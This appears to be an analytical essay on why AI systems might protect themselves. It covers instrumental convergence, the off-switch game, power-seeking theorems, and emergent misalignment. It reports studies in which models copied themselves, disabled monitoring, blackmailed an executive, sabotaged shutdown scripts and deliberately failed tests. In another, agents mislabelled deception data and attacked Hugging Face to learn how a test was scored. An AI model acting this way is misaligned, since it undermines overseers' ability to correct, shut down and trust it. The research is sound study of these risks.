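The systems that solved those problems had no stake in their own survival, but a machine like that may still protect itself. Most goals take time to reach, and a machine that stops working too soon will not reach them. A machine without a survival instinct could therefore avoid damage and shutdown in order to reach its goal.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

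The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented this argument at a conference in 2008. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), describes a robot built only to play chess. Being turned off would stop it from playing, so it would rate that outcome very low and try to prevent it. Unless its designers took great care, it would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Omohundro thought the same was true of any sufficiently powerful system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he says that his nine-year-old nephew understands the argument easily, but that some people at his lectures had stood up and screamed at him.

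The paper behind the talk, *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), calls such tendencies "drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests a felt urge that someone might resist through willpower. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The chess robot's self-protection is also an instrumental goal, and it doesn't build up like hunger.

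Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalises the argument. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as staying in operation, keeping the same final goals and gaining resources, because these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom can therefore predict something about an artificial mind's behaviour even though his orthogonality thesis allows it to have almost any final goal.

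Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, put the point more simply by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page answering a common question about AI, describes a coffee-fetching robot that won't walk in front of a truck because it couldn't bring the coffee if it were smashed.

Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. It can run straight across the road, which works 90 per cent of the time, or use the crossing, which works 99 per cent of the time. It fails only when a vehicle destroys it. Running scores 0.9 on average and the crossing scores 0.99, so the robot uses the crossing, even though its own condition doesn't count towards the score.

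If the order is for ten cups, each needing a separate trip, a robot that always runs will deliver 5.9 cups on average before a vehicle hits it or it completes the order. One that always uses the crossing will deliver 9.5. A longer task gives the robot more reason to protect itself, but it has no reason to do so once it has delivered the last cup.

The robot will also take risks if caution lowers its expected score too much. If crossing carefully is so slow that the coffee arrives lukewarm and scores only 0.85, the careful route has an expected score of 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.84, so the robot runs instead.

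### When another machine can finish the job

Now suppose a second robot is waiting in the kitchen and will certainly deliver the coffee if the first one fails. The coffee arrives whichever route the first robot takes, so the robot has no reason to prefer the crossing. It will run instead if running saves even a second and the owner likes quick service.

If the second robot is less reliable and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, running gives a 99 per cent chance of coffee and using the crossing gives 99.9 per cent. The advantage of being careful shrinks from nine percentage points to less than one. But if the second robot has orders to bring tea, it doesn't help, and the first robot is as cautious as when it was alone.

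Bostrom makes a similar point about software, which can make exact copies of itself. He thinks that preserving any particular copy may matter little to such an agent, while preserving its final goals may matter a great deal. An animal can't copy itself this way, so if a rabbit starves, the survival of other rabbits doesn't preserve it.

The motive also depends on how sure the robot is that it understands its job. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in 2017 in a model called the off-switch game. Suppose the owner can stop the robot but makes the wrong decision one time in ten. If the robot is certain that coffee is worth 1 to the owner, disabling the switch scores 1 and leaving it alone scores 0.9, so the robot disables it.

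But suppose the robot thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that coffee would make the owner ill, which would score −1. Disabling the switch then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot leaves the switch alone, the owner lets through nine tenths of the good deliveries and only a tenth of the bad ones, which scores 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.5. The robot does better by letting the owner stop it. A designer can therefore weaken or remove the motive to resist shutdown without making the robot less intelligent.

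### Hinton, Mitchell and Di Paolo on the will to survive

In a lecture at the Royal Institution in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers planned to replace it. He concluded that it really did not want anyone to shut it down. Quanta Magazine looked at the transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that "Nothing else matters". They had also given it a company email saying that the company was abandoning this aim and shutting the chatbot down, and explaining how the chatbot could copy itself.

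When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he defended his more modest claim that a capable agent will derive survival as a subgoal. The Apollo transcripts are poor evidence that the chatbot wanted to survive as people do, but they fit Hinton's claim fairly well, because the chatbot had a goal that would fail if the chatbot were gone. But it had to work out very little for itself, since the email contained most of the plan.

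Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that this was "a very old argument" resting on a wrong assumption about how intelligence works. In her example, a person who agrees to get someone a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can interfere. People don't go to such extremes because they also care about sleep, their friends and staying out of prison. But they do look both ways before crossing the road. Mitchell's example is a good reason to doubt that a machine with many goals would go to extremes for one of them, but not a reason to doubt that it would take ordinary precautions.

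Ezequiel Di Paolo's enactive view holds that self-preservation has to be the core goal of any being that cares about something, so it cannot be a subgoal, as Hinton suggests. If this is only a claim about caring, it is compatible with the coffee robot, which need not care about itself or even about coffee. But it is wrong if it is meant to describe behaviour, because the robot at the crossing keeps itself intact only to deliver the coffee.

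The two kinds of self-preservation lead to different behaviour when survival conflicts with the task. A machine whose core goal was survival would usually save itself, while the coffee robot would wreck itself if that was the surest way to deliver the coffee. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* describes a test of this kind, in which agents had to cross a lethal poison zone to fetch treasure. The larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, went for the treasure every time. This is the expected result if survival was not their core goal, but it is weak evidence because the poison was simulated and could not harm the models.

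### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The coffee robot's goal is known, but several researchers have tried to prove results about machines whose goals are not. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021.

In a simplified case, a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hall with three rooms and stay in any one of them. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four possible endings. Being off gets the highest reward in six of them, so in the other 18 the robot does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that this counting argument extends to a large class of problems. If two choices lead to separate sets of possible futures, and the first set contains a relabelled copy of the second, then for any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many ways of reshuffling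 them favour the first choice as favour the second. Shutdown usually leads to a single unchanging state, so more of the reshuffled assignments tend to favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts the theorems but denies that they support fears of machines disempowering humanity. He points out that power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, and that an agent can pursue some power without wanting enough to endanger everyone. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

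Thorstad also argues that counting futures is a poor guide to behaviour. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the robot can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states in which the robot counts different sheep, the simplified case has 23 possible endings, and 20 out of 23 ways of assigning rewards put the highest reward in Dreamland. By this counting, most robots would choose to count sheep forever. If so, it is easy to make a robot harmless. But if the reasoning fails because a sensible robot would see little difference between one sheep and another, then we can't predict what the robot will do from the number of futures.

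Thorstad's last objection is that nobody trains a machine by shuffling rewards at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The reverse preference is an equally possible arrangement of values, but he does not think that makes him lucky to have avoided it. This objection is strong if training has worked reasonably well, but weaker if training has gone wrong in a way nobody understands, since people would then know little about the machine's goals.

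In a 2024 work, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent and that agents with unknown goals may lean towards keeping their options open, but he does not think this makes them seek power. As Thorstad explains, Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between these views. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of chances of outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent that survives can do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed, or it can do something else. Survival therefore offers everything that destruction offers, and usually more. Tarsney proves that when one range contains another, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than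 not to pick the larger one, and is almost certain to do so if the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction.

Most real choices aren't like this, because each option allows something that the other rules out. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can settle all such cases without some knowledge of the agent's goals. Suppose a machine serves one of three drinks at random. An agent can ban one drink, which leaves a one in two chance of each of the others, or favour one drink, which then comes up three times in five while the others come up once in five each. An agent that hates one drink and likes the other two equally should ban the one it hates, because it then always gets a drink it likes, compared with four times in five if it favours one of those two. An agent that likes only one drink should favour it, because three in five is better than one in two. Ranking the two options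 by power therefore can't predict what both agents will do.

Tarsney adds that the results would be more predictive if a machine had a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because that makes almost any goal easier to achieve. They are less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power has risks and drawbacks. The same applies to resisting shutdown. A robot that fights its owner to avoid being switched off may survive, but the owner might then stop trusting it with the money it needs to buy coffee.

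### How often models act to protect themselves

Whether a particular AI system will resist shutdown therefore depends on its goals and habits, and researchers have to test for that. In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in 142 scenarios where the agents faced decisions about their own future. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent discovers a fault in its own dose checks. It ought to file a safety report, but the report will get it deactivated. A simulated person raises the problem, leaves the decision to the agent and says nothing more.

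Two AI judges rated what each agent said and did, and fixed rules were used to check whether the agent had taken the necessary step with its tools. Zhang and colleagues counted any behaviour that prevented, delayed or reversed the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. They also counted mild protests that ended in compliance. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents protected themselves in 26.4 per cent of runs. In 70 per cent of those runs, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

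The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 protected itself in 61 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. Agents resisted most often when they had to decide whether to give up access or computing power, and less often when they had to decide whether to accept shutdown. These figures don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues wrote most of the scenarios to put pressure on the agent.

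### Instructions, stories, habits and reasoning

A model might resist shutdown because someone gave it a goal to pursue at all costs, because it is imitating human writing, because it learned a habit in training, or because it worked out that survival would help with its task. The changes to a test that should reduce the behaviour are different for each explanation.

The wording of a model's instructions affects how often it schemes. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews Apollo's tests of OpenAI's o1 model, which had a strongly worded goal and found messages saying that another model would replace it. It tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1 per cent. Google DeepMind reported a similar effect in March 2026, according to Fortune's *AI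 models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). When its researchers removed language stressing the goal's importance, models almost never schemed to preserve themselves. The researchers said companies hardly ever use such language in real prompts.

Stories are another likely source, because people have written a great deal about machines that resist being shut down, and some test prompts read like the start of such a story. The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) asks a model for the "superficial" thoughts it would show to users and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever know. A model trained on enough novels can infer what kind of inner thoughts are expected. Imitation might also explain why models sometimes protect each other. Toback, in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes an April 2026 study in which seven models disobeyed instructions in order to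 protect other AI agents from shutdown. The models' own survival was not at stake, but they could have been imitating the loyalty to friends and colleagues that is common in human writing.

A test that Anthropic published in 2025 also provides evidence about imitation. Sixteen models read a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Several tried to blackmail the executive. Chin reports that Anthropic later trained Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65 to 19 per cent. More recent Claude models score at or close to zero on the original test. If the stories helped to reduce blackmail, stories about badly behaved AIs may have contributed to it, although the safety principles may account for much of the reduction.

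Knowing that a situation is artificial affects some models, but playing along with an obvious test doesn't explain all of their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. In their own scenarios, telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced self-protection only from 68 to 60 per cent.

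The best evidence for a trained habit comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 early runs, but in only 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. The finished study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Clearer instructions reduced resistance in most models but didn't eliminate it. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers usually put their own rules.

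Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that models in the Palisade tests resisted shutdown even when the instructions made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off. A model would have reason to object to that if it were determined to finish its maths problems, but not if its concern were for itself. The Palisade researchers did find more resistance when they told models "You will never run again", which might suggest a fear of death or a taste for drama. However, one reader who repeated the test, in the discussion of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that a very similar line made no appreciable difference.

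According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the researchers think the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions. If training rewards a model for correct answers but not for stopping when asked, the model may learn to treat a shutdown script like any other obstacle, without needing to reason about survival.

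If models protect themselves because they reason that a task depends on them, they should resist less when another machine can finish the job. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by varying how likely the work was to fail without the agent. When they lowered that risk, agents protected themselves and cited the task in about 6 per cent of runs, down from 12 per cent. Another comparison also supports this explanation. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes, so it may well have been protecting the clinic.

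Other comparisons are harder to explain by the agent's task. In one scenario, an agent took a short knowledge test. It deliberately answered wrongly in 24 per cent of runs when doing well meant that another model would take over and its own weights would be erased, compared with 5 per cent when nothing depended on the score. In another scenario, agents labelled transcripts to train a detector of deception. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21 per cent of runs when the detector would monitor the agent itself, but in 7 per cent when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

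So some of the behaviour depends on whether the agent itself is affected. The agents might have reasoned that replacement would stop them from pursuing a goal, or they might have been imitating threatened characters in stories. Researchers could test this by telling each agent exactly what would replace it. An agent protecting a goal should accept a replacement that would pursue the same goal equally well, and resist one with a different goal. An agent imitating a character who is afraid to die should resist both.

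### What the Hugging Face agents were trying to do

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main apparent motive was to learn how the test was scored, rather than to protect themselves. They wanted a passing score on tasks that many of them believed were impossible.

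The agents were often willing to give up their own continued operation. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, and some crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the rest. The agent that set up the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. Similarly, the coffee robot would have less reason to keep itself running if a reliable colleague could fetch the coffee. In 2012, Bostrom suggested that a population of software agents might be easier to understand by following its goals than by following its individual members.

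These agents' behavior doesn't show that they would have accepted anything. The model's weights remain after a run ends, and an agent that had almost used up its budget, or thought it had already failed, gave up very little. At least one agent dropped a risky experiment because it might spoil its own task. Still, an animal-like drive to survive explains very little of what METR describes, though the attack was no less serious for that. A strong disposition to get a passing score, together with some inclination to help other agents, explains most of it.

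### Selection among competing systems

Systems can also come to behave as if they wanted to survive, because those that behave otherwise disappear. This can happen without any system reasoning about survival or imitating anyone.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and ten of them have a fault that makes them hard to shut down. Each week, an ordinary agent has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a faulty one has a 90 per cent chance. The company replaces the lost agents by copying survivors at random. The ratio of faulty to ordinary agents grows by an eighth every week, so after about 39 weeks half of the agents will have the fault. None of the agents has survival as a goal, and nobody at the company wanted the fault to spread.

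Omohundro argues that markets tend to make agents more consistent, much as natural selection does with animals, because competitors can make money from inconsistent preferences. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could go round in circles, paying for every trip. A consistent agent need not value its own survival, but if it has any long-term goal, it will be better at noticing when survival would help achieve it.

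At present, people do most of the selecting among AI models, and they often select for something other than survival. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but soon brought it back because users missed it. The model had not planned its return. Developers can also select against self-preservation by refusing to release models that resist shutdown, just as dog breeders select against aggression by not breeding from dogs that bite.

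Human control of this kind would weaken if agents could copy themselves and pay for their own computing. Agents that looked for resources when they ran short would last longer than those that didn't, and over many generations selection could favour a drive, meaning an internal state that grew more urgent as resources ran down. Competition between agents would have produced this drive in machines that were already capable.

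People can also select the wrong models if they check the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues found that in 35 per cent of the cases where agents protected themselves, the agent promised to take the necessary step and never did. A developer who read only the conversations would reject the models that objected openly and keep the ones that agreed and then did nothing.

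## Whether a narrow system can give itself general goals

Omohundro's chess robot would resist shutdown and copy itself onto other machines to keep playing. AlphaZero has never done anything like this, although it plays far better than any person. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that it never will, however much it improves, because its goal applies only to a chessboard. They reject a scenario they find in Bostrom's work, in which a system with a limited job becomes a general agent, able to act in many kinds of situation, as a side effect of getting better at the job. If they are right, someone or something has to supply a general goal before a machine can pursue one.

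### Maps and destinations

Jebari and Lundborg use the belief and desire model of action, which philosophers often trace to David Hume. In this model, an agent acts because it has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. Beliefs are usually compared to a map and desires to a destination. A traveller with a better map will reach Leeds sooner, but no map gives the traveller a desire to go there.

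They say an agent desires an outcome if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that outcome about. This definition doesn't mention feelings, so a desire need not be an appetite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the same definition and describes such theories as the most widely held. Other theories require more, such as taking pleasure in the thought of the outcome or seeing it as good, and on those theories AlphaZero probably has no desires.

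Jebari and Lundborg avoid much of this dispute by following the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing beliefs and desires to anything when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, arguing that if such descriptions are useful, this is good evidence that AI systems really are agents.

### What makes a desire productive

Some desires, which Jebari and Lundborg call productive, can direct behaviour in many more situations than others. They combine with beliefs to produce new, more specific desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that notices some salad comes to want that salad, and if a fence is in the way, it may come to want to get under the fence.

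AlphaZero's goal is to arrange the pieces into a winning position under the rules of chess. This may produce a subgoal of moving a pawn from d2 to d3, but never a goal about anything off the board. AlphaZero does not want to win chess matches in the way a person does. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

A thermostat's desire is narrower still. If it wanted to keep a room comfortable, it would be stupid for not closing the blinds on a hot day. On their account, it wants only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain reading. It does this perfectly, even when the sun is shining on the thermometer and the room is cool.

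Jebari and Lundborg therefore call AlphaZero superintelligent with regard to its own goal, and a cat generally intelligent but not superintelligent. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* objects that a rock would be superintelligent too, if its goal were to behave like a rock. The objection to their use of the word is fair, but their argument about desires doesn't depend on that use.

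A machine that wants to maximise the number of paperclips has a productive desire. If it believed people would try to stop it, it would want to remove the threat, and if it thought beating AlphaZero would lead to more paperclips, it would want to play chess. It never gets hungry and need not value its survival for its own sake. The argument therefore supports a requirement for broad goals but not for bodily needs.

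Needs don't guarantee broad goals either. A robot that follows a painted line to its charger whenever its battery falls below 20 per cent needs the charge, but its desire is about as narrow as the thermostat's. Jebari and Lundborg think, however, that pain works as a very general instruction in animals. Someone who burns a hand on a pan will be careful with irons and radiators too, whereas AlphaZero learns nothing about Tetris from being penalised for losing at chess. This helps explain how animals came to have broad goals without a designer, but a machine can have a designer.

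### Why improvement would not broaden the goal

Jebari and Lundborg start from the claim that evidence can correct beliefs but not desires. Looking out of the window can show someone that it isn't raining, but it can't show that wanting rain is a mistake. They infer that an agent can get a new desire only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

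Jebari and Lundborg add that a narrow desire cannot produce a broader one. The desire to win at chess can produce the desire to move a pawn to d3, but not the other way around. Similarly, AlphaZero won't come to want paperclips, however good it gets at chess. Self-improvement can make a narrow agent better at reaching its goal, but it doesn't change the goal. People could still build a general agent, which Jebari and Lundborg regard as good news because people can monitor and limit what they build.

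Some philosophers reject the starting point. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) reports Peter Railton's view that experience corrects desires much as it corrects beliefs. On his view, a desire comes with a positive expectation, and people learn what to desire by comparing that expectation with what they get. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post on Railton's view, gives the example of wanting to try an exotic fruit because it might have a new and pleasant taste. If the fruit is disgusting, the desire fades. But the post suggests that the person wanted the fruit only as a means to a pleasant taste. If so, tasting it corrected a belief about where to find pleasant tastes, and the desire for them remained.

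Means can also become ends. In Timothy Schroeder's proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. Its mother's presence often comes before both, so reward learning makes the baby want her for her own sake, whether or not it realises that she is useful. This new desire came from older ones, as Jebari and Lundborg require, but it isn't obviously narrower than those desires. A child who wants its mother's company may crawl after her when it is fed and dry, and later learn to talk to her. Reasoning from ends to means usually makes a goal more specific, but learning by association can attach value to anything that regularly comes before a reward.

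AlphaZero can't broaden its desires in this way, because only board positions ever precede its reward. So its narrow view of the world limits it as much as its desire does. By Jebari and Lundborg's definition, an agent that desires a winning position is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring one about. If AlphaZero had a voice and understood people, that might include talking its opponent into a blunder. Jebari and Lundborg can exclude this by making the limits of the chessboard part of the desire, but AlphaZero's behaviour is poor evidence that its desire has those limits, since it has only ever been able to move pieces.

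### Evolution, training and the boundary of the agent

Jebari and Lundborg argue that evolution does not show that a narrow system can give itself general goals. The first living things did little more than copy themselves, and some of their descendants want things like friendship and revenge, but no organism made this change to itself. Natural selection made it from outside, as a programmer might, over billions of years. They expect a similar process in computers to be slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it.

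Training can do something similar much faster. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* uses the example of an AI learning the computer game StarCraft. The AI starts with no desires, and an optimiser, which is part of the software, adjusts the AI's parameters until it is disposed to win. One can call the optimiser an outside influence, but one can also describe the player and the optimiser as two parts of a single agent. In a complex enough environment, that agent might become general through its own activity. The reply adds that Bostrom's own example was an evolutionary search, which is a kind of optimiser.

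Language models are a more revealing case than AlphaZero. Their first training task, predicting text, looks as narrow as AlphaZero's, but a model can learn people's goals and ways of pursuing them from their writing, just as it learns their sense of what is relevant. A reader of the reply made this objection, with GPT-3, an early language model, as the example.

Developers chose the training text and later trained models to follow instructions, so the models did not broaden their goals on their own. But nobody had to program in a broad goal. The conclusion that general agency needs an outside influence therefore holds only if a training process with unplanned results counts as one, which makes the conclusion much less reassuring.

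### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a language model's behaviour in unrelated areas (described in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on only examples of insecure computer code. Afterwards the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

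Domingues and colleagues tested the effect in eight models with 13 training datasets. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training. For all but one dataset, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so further training alone did not cause the effect.

GPT-4o could already discuss violence, money and the future of humanity before this training, so this is not a clear case of a narrow desire, to write bad code, producing much broader ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could predict where the effect would appear by examining models before the harmful training. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in a model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the model's answer tended to be after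 training. The average correlation between distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order of the answers perfectly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how it would score afterwards.

The effects of the harmful training therefore seem to have spread along connections the models had already learned. AlphaZero has no such connections, so retraining it to lose at chess would affect only its chess.

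Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far. Some think fine-tuning strengthens an evil persona already present in the model. Li and colleagues reject this because models they told to act evil did not show the same pattern with distance. The change can be easy to undo. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on a few correct examples suppressed it, even when the examples came from a different subject.

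Fine-tuning can also give a model preferences that resemble those of a living thing. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers used 600 examples to train GPT-4.1 to say that it was conscious and had feelings, while still calling itself an AI. The model then sometimes expressed sadness about shutdown. It also expressed a desire for lasting memory and more independence, and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. None of these preferences appeared in the examples.

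The model showed no clear wish for a body, and it acted on its new preferences only when the researchers invited it to. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports a smaller shift in two open-weight models. The model acquired these preferences without any needs, and they could have come from what people have written about conscious beings.

### Iron Ore AI and goals given in a sentence

Jebari and Lundborg consider an objection involving an imaginary machine called Iron Ore AI. Its makers think it is specialised because it knows very little, but they have given it the productive desire to make pig iron from iron ore. It works out that it could make more iron if it were more intelligent, so it improves itself. It then learns that a lot of ore lies under human settlements, decides that removing the settlements is the best way to reach it, and plans how to keep people from interfering.

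They don't count this as a narrow agent becoming general, because the machine had a broad goal from the start. Like a dog, it was a general agent with limited intelligence. They also doubt anyone would build such a machine by mistake, because the desires of existing machines are much more specific than people suppose. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may desire only to turn at a random angle when it bumps into something, not to clean the room.

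But a machine with a broad goal and little knowledge can behave like one with a narrow goal. As long as Iron Ore AI knew only about its furnace, it would adjust the temperature much as an ordinary controller would. The reader who raised GPT-3 complained that trying the two machines seems to be the only way to tell them apart. An engineer can read the vacuum cleaner's rules, but reading a goal from a neural network's weights is much harder.

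Anyone can now give a language-model agent a broad goal in a sentence, so it is no longer as reasonable as it was in 2020 to think that only someone who wanted a general agent would build one like this. The manager of an ironworks could ask for more pig iron from an agent that already knows about geology, property law and town councils, without ever having thought about general agency. Unlike Iron Ore AI, which had its goal before it knew much about the world, this agent would already have the knowledge when it got the goal. Whether it would consider removing a town depends on its other dispositions, including any that lead it to refuse harmful plans.

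An instruction can also change preferences it doesn't mention. *Consciousness Cluster* reports that when the ordinary GPT-4.1 was told to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions as with fine-tuning, but much more strongly. The model may only have been playing a part, but a part can direct behaviour in many situations, which is all a productive desire has to do.

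The sentence that gives a system its goal doesn't have to come from a person. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that in the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site. The goal came from outside each of those agents but from inside the group, so whether the system gave itself the goal depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent, as it does in training. Even so, the agents probably attacked the site to pass the test that people had set.

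*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies a version of the belief and desire model to language-model agents and describes a safeguard called an adoption filter, which checks a possible goal before the agent commits to a plan, if necessary by asking a person to approve it. But *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that advanced agents break complex goals into subgoals. The agent at the ironworks might produce hundreds of subgoals a day, and a tired manager could easily approve "buy the land next to the school" along with the orders for coke and limestone.

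## Where an intelligence explosion needs a motive

An AI company can ask an agent to build a better AI system. If such requests can start an intelligence explosion and keep it going, the machines need no drives of their own. David Chalmers's version of Good's argument is precise enough for us to check where it requires a motive.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows.

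1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades.

He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that people may learn to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He supports the second by noting that people can usually improve a method such as machine learning once it works. The third depends on his "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 per cent gain led only to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

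Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers assumes that someone who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. A defeater can therefore be situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational.

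Chalmers divides motivational defeaters into disinclination and active prevention. Most people might stop wanting to create AI+, or an AI+ might not want to create a successor, either because people designed it that way or because it realised that a successor would be against its interests. Governments might prevent the research by law, money or force, and an AI+ might prevent it too. When Chalmers discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then create AI+ first.

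A defender of the singularity can answer that a single AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent systems would be enough. Chalmers thinks this is probably right if that system is the first AI+, but earlier ones may be able to control it if it isn't. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

A company that badly wanted AI++ could supply the motive as well as a machine could, if it had an AI+ that followed instructions. Chalmers has some doubts, because he expects AI that carries out tasks but "lacks goals of its own" to be limited, along with any explosion that relies on it. He was thinking of systems whose designers had deliberately restricted their abilities. Language-model agents now do a wide range of work on request, so lacking goals of their own no longer implies that AI systems have such narrow abilities.

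Claims that machines must have needs bear on different parts of Chalmers's argument. If only a system with needs can judge relevance, learn robustly or make discoveries, a machine without needs may lack the capacity that the premises require. In a 2012 commentary, Heylighen suggested that a lack of values might act like a shortage of resources and make an explosion level off. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, which an AI could have. The claim that only systems with needs can keep improving themselves concerns defeaters, which stop a machine from using a capacity it has. Someone can ask a machine to design a better one if it has the ability but no motive, but asking won't help if it can't tell a promising design from a useless one.

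### Boyden's unmotivated machine

In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), the neuroscientist Ed Boyden argued that a series of machines, each building a more intelligent one, "might quickly sputter out" if their motivation did not keep up with their intelligence. A very intelligent machine might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, conclude that inventing a better machine is pointless, and play video games instead. It might also see so many possible actions that it could not choose between them. Boyden therefore wanted designers to build in "motivation amplification", a continuing desire to give each new generation self-sustaining motivation.

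Boyden compared the possible outcomes to repeating a mathematical operation. Doubling 16 repeatedly gives 32, 64, 128 and so on without limit, as in an intelligence explosion. Taking square roots instead gives 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on, approaching 1, which is a fixed point because it is its own square root. He feared that a society could also settle at a fixed point, for example with everyone watching videos forever.

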